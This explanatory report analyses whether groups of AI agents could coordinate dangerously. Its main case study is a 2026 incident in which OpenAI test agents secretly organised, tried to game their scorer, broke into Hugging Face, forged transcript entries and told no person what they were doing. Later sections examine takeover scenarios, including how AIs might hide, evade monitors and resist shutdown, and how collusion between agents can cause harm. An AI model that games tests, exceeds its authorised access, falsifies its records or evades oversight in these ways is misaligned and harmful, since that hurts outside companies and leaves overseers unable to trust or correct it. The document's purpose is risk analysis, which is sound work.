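These experiments did not give the same jobs to teams of people, so they don't directly compare AI groups with human ones. Even without that comparison, AI groups already have a clear advantage in speed and numbers on jobs that can be split into separate parts and checked automatically. OpenAI launched its effort on a Tuesday and had the proof on Saturday, and no university could hire and brief thousands of mathematicians in that time. The search for security flaws can also be split up and checked automatically, so the evidence for dangerous coordination is strongest for cyberattacks.

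People still seem to be better at large projects whose parts depend on each other and whose quality is hard to test. The groups of agents did not produce polished browsers or enjoyable games, as human companies regularly do. People may not keep this advantage for long. Anthropic concludes that coordination does not simply follow from greater intelligence, but its newest models did best in several of its tests, and Mythos 5 was by far the best at pooling information.

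The evidence is weakest for the idea that copies will reliably put the group's interest first. They cooperated when they had the same task and fought when they did not. A group trying to seize power would need a common goal that outweighed its members' separate instructions. It would also have to carry out steps that depend on each other while people tried to stop it, which is much harder than looking for flaws in 15 programs that nobody is defending.

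## What did OpenAI's agents do when they organised themselves in July 2026?

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents found a way to message each other during a security test that OpenAI had meant each of them to work on alone. They shared discoveries and divided up work, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person told them to do this. They were trying to pass the test, and many had concluded that they couldn't pass it honestly.

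The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It reconstructs events from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote down as it worked. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) on the same day, 26 August, together with a longer technical report.

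### Why the agents tried to cheat

The test, called ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known security flaw, which the agent has to use to get a secret code. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, so it ran the test without many of the safeguards that its customers' models have. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

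Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The longer OpenAI let an agent work, the more likely it was to start looking for a way around its task and to come across the other agents.

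Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the secret code for any task. But they had read the research paper describing the test, and concluded from it that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They spent most of the following days looking for ways to make a stolen answer look legitimate. Most of those who attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how the scorer worked.

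OpenAI's version of the test did not check transcripts. Any of the agents could have passed by submitting the code it already had, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved any agent's score. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and here hundreds of them organised their work around the same false belief. People who had read the same paper might have believed it too, but one of them might have tested the belief by submitting the code.

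Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Most of the agents gave several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Passwords or computers that the group could share | 66 |
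| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. The overall picture fits OpenAI's account, in which the agents attacked Hugging Face to get a better score and had no particular interest in harming it.

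Training had probably encouraged this. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that complex forms of cheating had become more common as the run went on. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

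### From one request for help to hundreds of agents

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on the test, each on its own isolated virtual computer. They could all reach one shared service, which they needed to install software. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed traces of other agents on the service and posted a request for help there. Others soon came across the message and replied, and one of them wrote, "We've found other agents!"

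Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. Many more joined on 10 and 11 July as OpenAI launched new batches of agents. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were still a small minority of the agents taking the test.

The group did not depend on one unusually inventive agent. Another message board had appeared about five hours earlier but attracted fewer users. Agents had also been leaving notes for each other during training since May, when one asked whether anybody had a file it needed. OpenAI thinks the habit came from exercises that trained agents to work together.

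On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face passwords exposed on the internet and shared them with the group. Early the next morning, the same agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems. At that point, about 20% of the agents on the board were involved in the attack. After another agent confirmed the weakness, the figure rose to over 90% within hours.

This looks like one of Granovetter's crowds, in which each person who joins makes it easier for the next. One agent knew that the attack went beyond its instructions but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But the rush also followed good evidence that the attack would work, and that evidence alone might have led many agents to join.

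The attackers ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They copied four private collections of code and a limited amount of other private data, and collected passwords for several of the company's systems.

### How they divided the work

About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task as the agent that had started the board, but a much larger computing budget. The older agent sent it a file of notes, and the newcomer became the group's main coordinator. It reasoned that it should find a way to delegate and "not own everything". It then assigned agents to three approaches: replacing the programs they had to break into with easier ones, altering the records of their own actions, and interfering with the scoring.

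This coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Its share was nearer 20% on 9 July and fell to about 5% by 11 July. The agents it chose often passed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received an assignment that originated with the coordinator. But the other nine-tenths of the assignments came from elsewhere, and other agents led the attack on Hugging Face, so no single agent commanded the whole group.

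Communication became a problem as the group grew. A group of 1,200 agents has about 719,000 possible pairs, and at first every message went into a single list. One agent created a personal mailbox, but no agent used it. Five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently unaware of the first mailbox, and other agents copied it.

The agents also developed rules for shared work. An agent could own a file, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a file that several agents needed disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate had a backup but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the backup when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

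Other agents used the rules badly or ignored them. One announced a risky plan and allowed about 40 seconds for objections. Another complained that agents were blocking its work and had disregarded its requests to pause. After an agent accidentally posted under someone else's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. They had sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. At least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

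Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone. For example, an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it could never see how the scoring worked. Some agents arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after they had stopped, and one of them revealed part of the command that started the scorer. But the group never found a general way to fool the scorer it imagined. The investigators couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

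### Agents that gave up their own runs

Many of the group's experiments could end an agent's run or make its task impossible. The main coordinator often appointed a recruiter, which looked for agents with little computing budget left and persuaded them to take the risk. One agent volunteered for a test that might crash it permanently, and promised to report back. When it hadn't done so after ten minutes, the others concluded it was gone and warned against repeating the test. On the evening of 9 July, seven agents stopped within five minutes, apparently because of another experiment on themselves.

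Recruiters could be insistent. One agent promised to take part in an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that it had nothing to lose and that the information would "save hundreds". The reluctant agent weighed the budget it would give up against the value to the others, and appears to have gone ahead.

Olson's theory of collective action predicts that members of a large group will free-ride, leaving others to do the work that benefits the group. Wijk and colleagues did not notice free-riding among the agents. The agents usually shared what they found, even when this didn't help with their own tasks, and rarely asked for something in return.

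However, many of the volunteers thought they had little to lose, because they had already seen the secret code for their task and believed the scorer would disqualify them for it. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated before agreeing to end its run. "Our own utility maybe already near zero," it reasoned. "Sacrifice rational." The agent that first suggested collecting information about the scorer in this way backed out when its own turn came. It estimated that its experiment had perhaps a 20% chance of spoiling its result and would add little to what the group knew, so it removed the program it had set up and submitted its answer.

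### Agents that refused

Some agents refused to take part. One decided that others were behaving maliciously and that it should avoid them. Another wrote: "Current board shows people gaining HF worker RCE, clearly unethical. We won't." (HF is Hugging Face, and RCE is the ability to run commands on someone else's computer.) OpenAI reports that a few agents took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

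More often, agents ruled out one step but carried on with the rest. One avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's servers because of the "huge ethical risks" but kept using stolen passwords. While the group was breaking into a company, another agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access, and asked the group about it. One of the others vetoed the email as a form of manipulation, and the first agent dropped the idea.

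Other agents' instructions could also override an agent's doubts. One agent stopped because it thought it should not attack a real company. Another then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

None of the agents told a person what was happening. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that had considered it. Some of these thought reporting was not their job, or saw no way to do it and did not look for one. Others posted their concerns on the message board instead.

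Their silence is unsurprising in itself. If each of 1,200 people had a 1% chance per year of revealing a secret, as in the earlier example of a conspiracy, they would have about an 85% chance of keeping it for five days. It is more worrying that so few agents thought of telling anyone, even though many had recognised they were doing something wrong.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a group of agents communicating in the same way during a run of ExploitGym. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents used the software service so heavily that it crashed, and OpenAI discovered that they had taken control of it.

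OpenAI erased the messages when it rebuilt the service, but the leaders handling the problem did not know that the agents had built a message board, or see why their communication mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day. People in the company had the important facts for six weeks, but those facts did not reach the people who could have acted on them, which is a good example of the control loss that Williamson described. Information spread faster among the agents, where one agent's discovery, posted on the board, could bring in hundreds of other agents the same day.

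OpenAI already used AI monitors to read the reasoning of many of its agents, but it had not applied them to these tests. It believes its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the incident, so this estimate benefits from hindsight.

The attack on Hugging Face ended before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended them, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents only on 20 July, after an alert about a separate intrusion. By then, agents had also gained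 full control of a group of computers in OpenAI's research network.

### Limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, agreed the list of questions with them, and could remove confidential information from their report. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge worrying that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, but they stand by their conclusions.

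Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than the three investigators could read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, they did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as routine work. The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol was lying to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had been.

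The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. About 7% of the transcripts contained fake entries that made an agent appear to have run a different command from the one it actually ran. The fakes the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but they could have missed better ones. The agents' reasoning suggests that they meant to fool the automated scorer, and they rarely discussed hiding anything from people.

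The counts of agents and messages are the most reliable part of the account. The investigators could trace nearly all of a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that wrote them. They are less sure about the agents' motives and warn that GPT-5.6 Sol may have made the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was.

### How close was this to a catastrophe?

The damage was small compared with the catastrophes researchers worry about, but OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Hugging Face's CEO, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the details and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence.

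It is unclear who is legally responsible when AI agents break into a company without instructions. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins pointed out that hacking is a crime only if someone does it knowingly, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. He also thought OpenAI's first announcement read more like publicity than an apology.

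Cotra, one of the investigators, gave a much more alarming assessment in a personal essay published shortly after the report. Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating developers had documented six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure was an impression of how far AI behaviour had moved, not a probability of takeover. In the earlier cases, single agents had changed the tests they were meant to pass or opened files containing the answers. In the July incident, more than a thousand agents worked on joint projects that continued after individual members stopped running.

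Cotra expected that within another six months, agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Such a group could recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group could gradually take control of the company and its next models. Something faintly like the first step happened on 19 July, when agents running on a different unreleased OpenAI model found digital keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of the software service.

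The second half of the way to a takeover may be much harder than the first. Agents would have to hide from the company's staff for months, whereas the ones in this incident made little effort to hide from people. Agents would also need a shared goal that lasted longer than a test. OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". It found that agents could be more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when given the instructions and software that its customers' models use. But agents had already been communicating without permission for two months during training, so the problem was not confined to one unlucky test. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

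The newsletter Platformer reported that Cotra's essay was one of two new accounts that revived the question of whether lawmakers should find ways to control the pace of AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, argued for slowing down in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* quotes his warning that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar tendencies could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers). Amodei thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

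The period Amodei named does not begin until March 2027, so it is too early to judge the forecast. Cybersecurity experts doubt that one group could take over the whole internet, because the internet consists of many separate systems and a botnet that large would need enormous resources. A group could still do serious damage by disrupting a few large companies that banks and airlines depend on. Investigators found ordinary technical faults after Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the American aviation authority had outages in November. Some people had suspected a rogue AI, but officials and the companies reported no evidence of an AI attack.

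Both warnings depend on what future agents will try to do, and the words these agents used are an uncertain guide to that. Patel and Cotra discussed the dangers of anthropomorphising the agents in an interview about the incident. An agent that writes about "sacrifice" may have no feelings about its fate and no loyalty to its group. It may be imitating how people write, or following a habit of cooperation that it learned in training. If the agents mainly treated messages from their peers as instructions, teaching them to distrust unauthorised orders should help a great deal. If they had come to value the group's success for its own sake, they might keep helping one another even after such training. The agent that obeyed the word "GO" fits the first explanation better, but the agents that shared discoveries unasked could fit either.

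The incident most strongly supports the coordination claim, one of the three behind the group scenario. Agents with separate tasks formed a working organisation within hours, with little free-riding and no person designing it. The incident does not show that agents generally coordinate better than people. Nearly all of them were copies of one model with the same problem to solve, yet they still got in each other's way and never achieved their main aim.

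The incident is weaker evidence that such a group could do great harm. The agents got past the defences of a real technology company, which goes well beyond finding flaws in programs that nobody is defending. But they did not have to keep going for long against people who knew about them, or do anything outside computer networks.

The case shows that a group of agents can do harm for a goal as ordinary as a test score. Hundreds of agents joined a crime that no person had asked for, many after noting that it was wrong. There is no sign that they wanted power except to pass the test and help other agents pass it. The investigation did not cover whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

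## Could AIs no smarter than people overpower humanity by numbers?

If hundreds of millions of AIs with human abilities turned against people together, they might well win. Holden Karnofsky made the best-known case for this in a 2022 essay on his personal blog, Cold Takes. His calculation of how many AIs a developer could run gives a much smaller number for today's models, but the world's stock of AI chips is growing so fast that it may be able to run hundreds of millions of agents within a few years. The weakest part of the argument is his assumption that all these AIs would act together.

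### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky imagined that in about 2036 a developer builds an AI that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. Creating this AI costs far more than running a copy of it, so once training is over, the developer can use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is more than a hundred times the size of the American armed forces, and equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

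The copies then earn money to pay for more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, until there may be billions of them. The last premise is that these copies, and perhaps AIs elsewhere, work together to overthrow humanity. Karnofsky compared them to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. People would have good reason to worry about such an enemy even though it could not physically reach them.

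The essay only outlines how this might happen. The AIs would behave well most of the time while people gave them more and more work, just as rebels usually avoid hopeless attacks on a government. They would need somewhere to operate where nobody could switch them off, which they might get by persuading or threatening people to help them, or by deceiving the companies that ran them. From there they could build up money, machinery and weapons until governments hesitated to attack them. Karnofsky offers these as examples and does not rely on any one of them.

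Karnofsky thinks that running only a few AIs might not be safe either. Most of the world's computers would then be available for an escaped AI to rent or break into, and it would have few competitors.

The essay's premise that AI could do any remote job looks much more plausible than it did in 2022. Groups of agents have since solved the Navier–Stokes problem and broken into a technology company. But they can't yet do every remote job. For example, they have trouble building a polished web browser or an enjoyable game.

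### How many copies could the training computers run?

Karnofsky's population comes from a short calculation:

copy-years = C / (r × 3.15 × 10^7)

Here C is the number of operations (single steps of arithmetic) needed to train the AI, and r is the number of operations per second needed to run one copy. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds. A copy-year is one copy running for a year.

Karnofsky took the inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who later helped investigate the July 2026 incident. Cotra estimated how much computing a human-level AI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain. If training takes 10^30 operations and running one copy takes 10^14 per second, the amount of computing used for training could run copies for a total of 10^16 seconds, or about 320 million years. That is enough to run 320 million copies for a year. If each worked at human speed without stopping,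 together they would put in as many hours as 1.3 billion people working 40-hour weeks.

Nobody has come close to a training run of 10^30 operations, which would have cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices. Developers have built very capable models with far less compute. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Assuming each copy takes as much compute to run as before, 10^26 operations would run only about 32,000 copies for a year, a population comparable to the staff of a large company.

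But 10^14 operations per second is a guess based on brains, and today's models may need less. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, used 100 to 600 billion operations for each token. It needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. Multiplying these figures and dividing by the 3,600 seconds in an hour gives 3 × 10^12 to 1.7 × 10^14 operations per second to keep up with a person. The table shows how much the choice of figure matters.

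| Operations for training | Operations per second for each copy | Copy-years |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 (Karnofsky's scenario) | 10^14 | 320 million |
| 10^26 (upper limit for most 2026 Claude models) | 1.7 × 10^14 | 19,000 |
| 10^26 | 10^14 | 32,000 |
| 10^26 | 3 × 10^12 | 1.1 million |

Even the highest figure for a current model is about 300 times smaller than Karnofsky's. Progress that makes AI cheaper to train has therefore weakened the claim that a developer would have hundreds of millions of copies as soon as training ended.

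Memory could reduce the number further. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. The 1,024 chips that reportedly trained it had enough computing power to run 125,000 copies at once, but only enough memory for about 90, because each copy takes up 350 gigabytes and each chip held 32. Sharing eases this limit, since a company can load a model's weights once and use them for many agents at the same time. Each agent still needs some memory of its own, and long tasks need more. Nintil doesn't think the number of AIs matters much anyway, since one very fast AI with at least human intelligence might be dangerous enough.

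### How many agents could today's chips run?

Developers now have far more computing power than they used for training, so training compute underestimates how many copies of a model they could run. Epoch AI estimates that in late 2025 the chips OpenAI used for running models could do about 10^25 operations a day. In ten days, they could do 10^26 operations, enough to train most of the 2026 Claude models.

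Spending follows the same pattern. Training Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, cost Anthropic a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a company figure in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), an article in a Hungarian business newspaper, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, only 27% of it on running models for paying customers. The rest went to training, research, free users and other purposes. If Anthropic gave up all of these, it could run nearly four times as many agents for paid work.

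Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI could run about 7 million "digital workers", meaning enough AI to do the work of 7 million people on tasks that AI can already do. It started from the roughly 19 trillion tokens that OpenAI's models were producing each day. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so by that measure OpenAI had 80 million workers. A second method, based on how many tokens GPT-5 needed for actual software tasks, gave between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two methods and gave a 90% range of 400,000 to about 300 million.

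Other estimates are just as rough. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), published on the personal website 01.me, estimates 6.8 million for the whole world, slightly fewer than Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI alone. The estimates differ partly because, as *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* points out, nobody has good measurements of how many tokens a given amount of useful work takes.

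The growth in the number of chips is easier to measure. Milkweed's *Compute as People* estimated that the world had the equivalent of 4 million H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, at the end of 2024. Each could do the work of about two experts, again only on tasks AI can do, so together they could match 8 million experts, compared with about a billion human knowledge workers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, the chips could run Karnofsky's 300 million workers in 2028 and a billion in 2029. More efficient models would bring those dates forward, while a shortage of money or electricity would delay them.

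The number of agents that could run is therefore growing towards Karnofsky's figure, but by a different route from the one in the essay. The route matters little, according to a comment on *Counting AGIs*, a post about the size of the first population of human-level AIs. Training hardware would limit that population for perhaps a few months, after which the AIs would run on most of the world's computers.

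But these chips have many owners and are used for many other jobs. The copies Karnofsky describes all start with one developer, so they would find it much easier to organise than agents spread across thousands of companies.

### Would the copies pay for more copies?

Karnofsky expected AIs to increase their numbers with money they earned themselves, and so far there is little sign of this. Világgazdaság cites a report that OpenAI will take in about $35 billion in 2026 but may still use up $45 billion of cash. AI companies and their suppliers have borrowed more than $500 billion this year. The number of agents has grown mostly because investors expect profits later, and people still decide how to spend the money.

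An AI agent costs less than a software engineer doing the same work, but running large numbers of agents is expensive. Epoch AI put the price of an hour of a software engineer's work at $1 to $10 with GPT-5, compared with $50 to $100 for the engineer. At the GPT-5 prices, running 300 million agents around the clock for a year would cost between $2.6 trillion and $26 trillion. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) quotes a Goldman Sachs estimate that the whole industry will invest $7.6 trillion in the six years to 2031. Buntz also reports that Uber apparently used up a year's AI budget in four months and now limits what each employee can spend.

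Models that reason for a long time before they answer can cost much more. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model used about $3,000 worth of computing per task on one reasoning test at its highest setting. If the first AIs to match people cost that much, nobody could afford hundreds of millions of them. This obstacle would probably be temporary. If costs fall fourfold each year, as Genewein and colleagues expect, a $3,000 task would cost about $3 after five years. Developers can also apply more computing to a problem by running many agents that think briefly, rather than a few that think for a long time.

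An economy probably also couldn't find useful work for so many new workers at once. If a trading company hired a million people tomorrow, its managers would not know what to tell them to do. Much valuable work depends on things that thinking does not speed up. A new drug often takes 10 to 15 years to reach patients because researchers have to test it on people and regulators have to approve it. Hundreds of millions of AI researchers might produce far more designs than anyone could build or test, and would have to wait a long time for income from them.

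AIs can at least do some of the managing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents in 2026 that delegate hours of work to other agents. According to Firstpost's *100 AI agents per worker* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has suggested that the company might have 75,000 employees working with 7.5 million agents in ten years. The work on the Navier–Stokes problem shows that one project can already use 10,000 agents. But 1,024 agents did only slightly better than 128 at recreating the document converter pandoc. A population of 300 million agents would be worth running only if there were a great many separate projects for them, and the agents' owners would have to think of those projects or let the agents do it.

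A group of AIs that wanted power would not have to sell products or satisfy regulators. But in Karnofsky's story, the AIs become numerous because they are useful, so anything that limits how many AIs people can use also limits the size of the group.

### How much depends on coordination?

Many small groups have ruled much larger populations. In 1901, fewer than 200,000 British people, including soldiers, lived in India and governed almost 300 million. They had better weapons, and they could also act together while their opponents were divided. A large population of AIs would be dangerous in the way Karnofsky feared only if it could act together too, so the argument depends heavily on the assumption of coordination.

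Recruiting helpers, controlling robots and defending territory would all have to fit into one plan. The AIs would need something like a military headquarters to keep an accurate picture of the world, change the plan as events unfolded and get the others to carry it out. A shared goal is not enough to organise hundreds of millions of agents in this way. Karnofsky's essay does not explain how they would build such a headquarters, or how accurate its picture of the world would have to be. It says little about how they would communicate, apart from a footnote suggesting that they could email each other.

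Anything AIs use to coordinate could also expose them. Investigators could read their emails, or pretend to be an AI and ask about the plan. So before agreeing on anything, the AIs would need a way to recognise each other that people couldn't imitate. Karnofsky replied that objections of this kind were outside the essay's scope, so the essay can't show how likely a takeover is.

The July 2026 incident made the assumption more plausible. OpenAI's staff could have read the agents' message board, but nobody was looking, so it lasted for days. The objection about emails therefore depends on how well people monitor the agents' messages. No single agent was in command, which suggests that a group can do harm without central control. Breaking into one company is still far easier than defeating every government, which the agents had no plan to do.

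### Could people switch them off?

AIs run on computers that people own, so people could cut the power. Karnofsky accepted that this would make a takeover harder but expected a large population of AIs to find a way around it.

The computers are fairly easy to find. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle own nearly all the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use. A fairly small number of companies could therefore shut down a large share of the most capable agents.

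Karnofsky suggested that AIs might hide a huge population in a small space, perhaps underground, but the electricity use would be very hard to hide. By Milkweed's estimate of two workers per chip, 300 million agents would need 150 million H100s. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so together they would use about 100 gigawatts, roughly a fifth of average American electricity consumption. Even if chips became ten times as efficient, the agents would need the output of about ten large nuclear reactors. Only a much smaller group could hide this way. Hundreds of millions of agents would have to run in ordinary data centres while appearing to do their normal work, a possibility Karnofsky also considered.

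People must know something is wrong before they can switch anything off. In July 2026, OpenAI learned only after the fact that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Karnofsky expected warning signs before a takeover but doubted that people would respond in time, because revolts can go quickly from apparent calm to open fighting. The July incident was itself a warning, and it came while agents still depended entirely on human companies.

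Shutting AIs down will also become more disruptive as people rely on them more. A company could turn off its coding agents tomorrow and fall behind on its work. If AIs ran hospitals, banks and the electricity grid, a government unsure whether it faced a revolt might hesitate to stop them all.

The AIs would depend on people for much more than electricity. Chips wear out, and making new ones takes mines, chemical plants and some of the world's most complicated factories. A group that killed everyone would have to do all this itself or eventually stop running. It would probably need an economy at least as large as a small city's, with many thousands of robots that could drive lorries, look after power stations and build more robots.

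The group would not need all of this immediately. It could use existing chips and salvage parts from old machines for years, perhaps decades, before it had to make new ones. It could also keep people alive to work for it, and Karnofsky counted enslavement as a form of defeat. The group's dependence on human workers therefore protects people better against extinction than against losing control. That protection will weaken as companies hand more physical work to robots.

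### Would rival AIs protect people?

Many companies and governments will have AI, so a group of AIs that attacked people might face other, equally capable AIs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* tracks the computing power of five leading developers, but others have much of the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s in the autumn of 2025. If the world's stock grew from Milkweed's figure of 4 million to 12 million that year, OpenAI had roughly a tenth of it. If all of OpenAI's agents had rebelled, the remaining hardware could have run about ten times as many agents against them.

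OpenAI's share is rising, however, because its computing power has grown about fourfold a year while the world's has grown threefold. If both trends continued, OpenAI would have more than half of the world's AI hardware in about six years. Such trends rarely last that long, but if one or two developers came to own most of the chips, other AIs would offer less protection.

Karnofsky thought that dividing AI among many owners would not help if the AIs were willing to side with each other against people. Only their numbers and equipment relative to humanity's would then matter. Hanson, quoted in *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait On AI Risk*, finds it implausible that all advanced AIs would naturally merge into one system and so escape the checks of competition.

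It is uncertain whether AIs with different goals would combine, and Drexler's proposals are meant to make combining harder. The AIs' owners would also try to prevent it. A bank would lose money if its trading agents started working for somebody else, so it has a reason to pay for other AIs to watch them. But even different models may side with each other if one developer built them, as agents running on two OpenAI models did in the July incident.

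### How would governments change the scenario?

Karnofsky's essay describes a company that uses copies of its AI to do research and make money, but does not describe the politics of 2036. Governments would probably play a much larger part, because an AI that could do the work of hundreds of millions of people would affect the balance of military power. The first country to have one might lead by only six months to two years, and would be under pressure to turn that lead into weapons, resources or territory while it lasted. Its rivals would have reason to steal the AI, sabotage it or quickly build their own with less safety testing.

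This rivalry could make a united revolt less likely, since governments would train their AIs to work against each other and watch them for signs of disloyalty. It could also make a revolt easier. A government that feared attack might put its AIs in guarded sites with their own power supply and give them control of weapons. The AIs would then have much of what Karnofsky thought they would need deception to get. Officials might also be slow to shut them down, because that would leave the country exposed to a rival whose AIs were still running.

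## Could groups of AI agents do great harm without a leader or a plan?

AI agents can together cause harm that none of them intends, much as drivers cause traffic jams. In 2010, for example, trading programs made a stock market crash worse. Some researchers think a similar process could one day take the economy out of human control, or even end in human extinction. Others reply that this could happen only if individual AI systems were already failing to do what their owners wanted.

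### Accidents, conflicts and cartels

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

| Failure | The agents' goals | Do people want them to cooperate? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Yes | The two driving models that blocked an ambulance |
| Conflict | Different, but not opposite | Yes | Agents that overfish a shared lake |
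| Collusion | The same or different | No | The programs that raised German petrol prices |

The lake example comes from a 2024 test by Piatti and colleagues, in which groups of language models shared fish, pasture or the right to pollute. Each agent gained by taking more, but the resource collapsed if they all took too much. The best of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Newer models cooperate better, but they still have the same incentive to take more.

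Harm can also come from programs that keep reacting to each other. In 2011, two programs on Amazon raised the price of a biology textbook to about $24 million. One set its price at 0.998 times its rival's, and the other at 1.27 times. Either rule would have been harmless against a seller with a fixed price, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.27 each round, which would take a $100 book to $24 million in about 52 rounds.

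The flash crash of 6 May 2010 was much more serious. The American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, while trading volume rose to almost eight times its level at the same time the day before. Later studies cited by Hammond and colleagues found that high-frequency trading programs did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market. An automatic five-second pause in an important futures market helped stop the fall, and prices recovered most of their losses that day. A similar process could cause a catastrophe only if it continued despite safeguards like this pause.

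### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) described how this might happen in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result no matter which people, companies or AI systems carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. It is agent-agnostic because anyone can walk in front. To keep one person away from the restaurant, it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than that person's.

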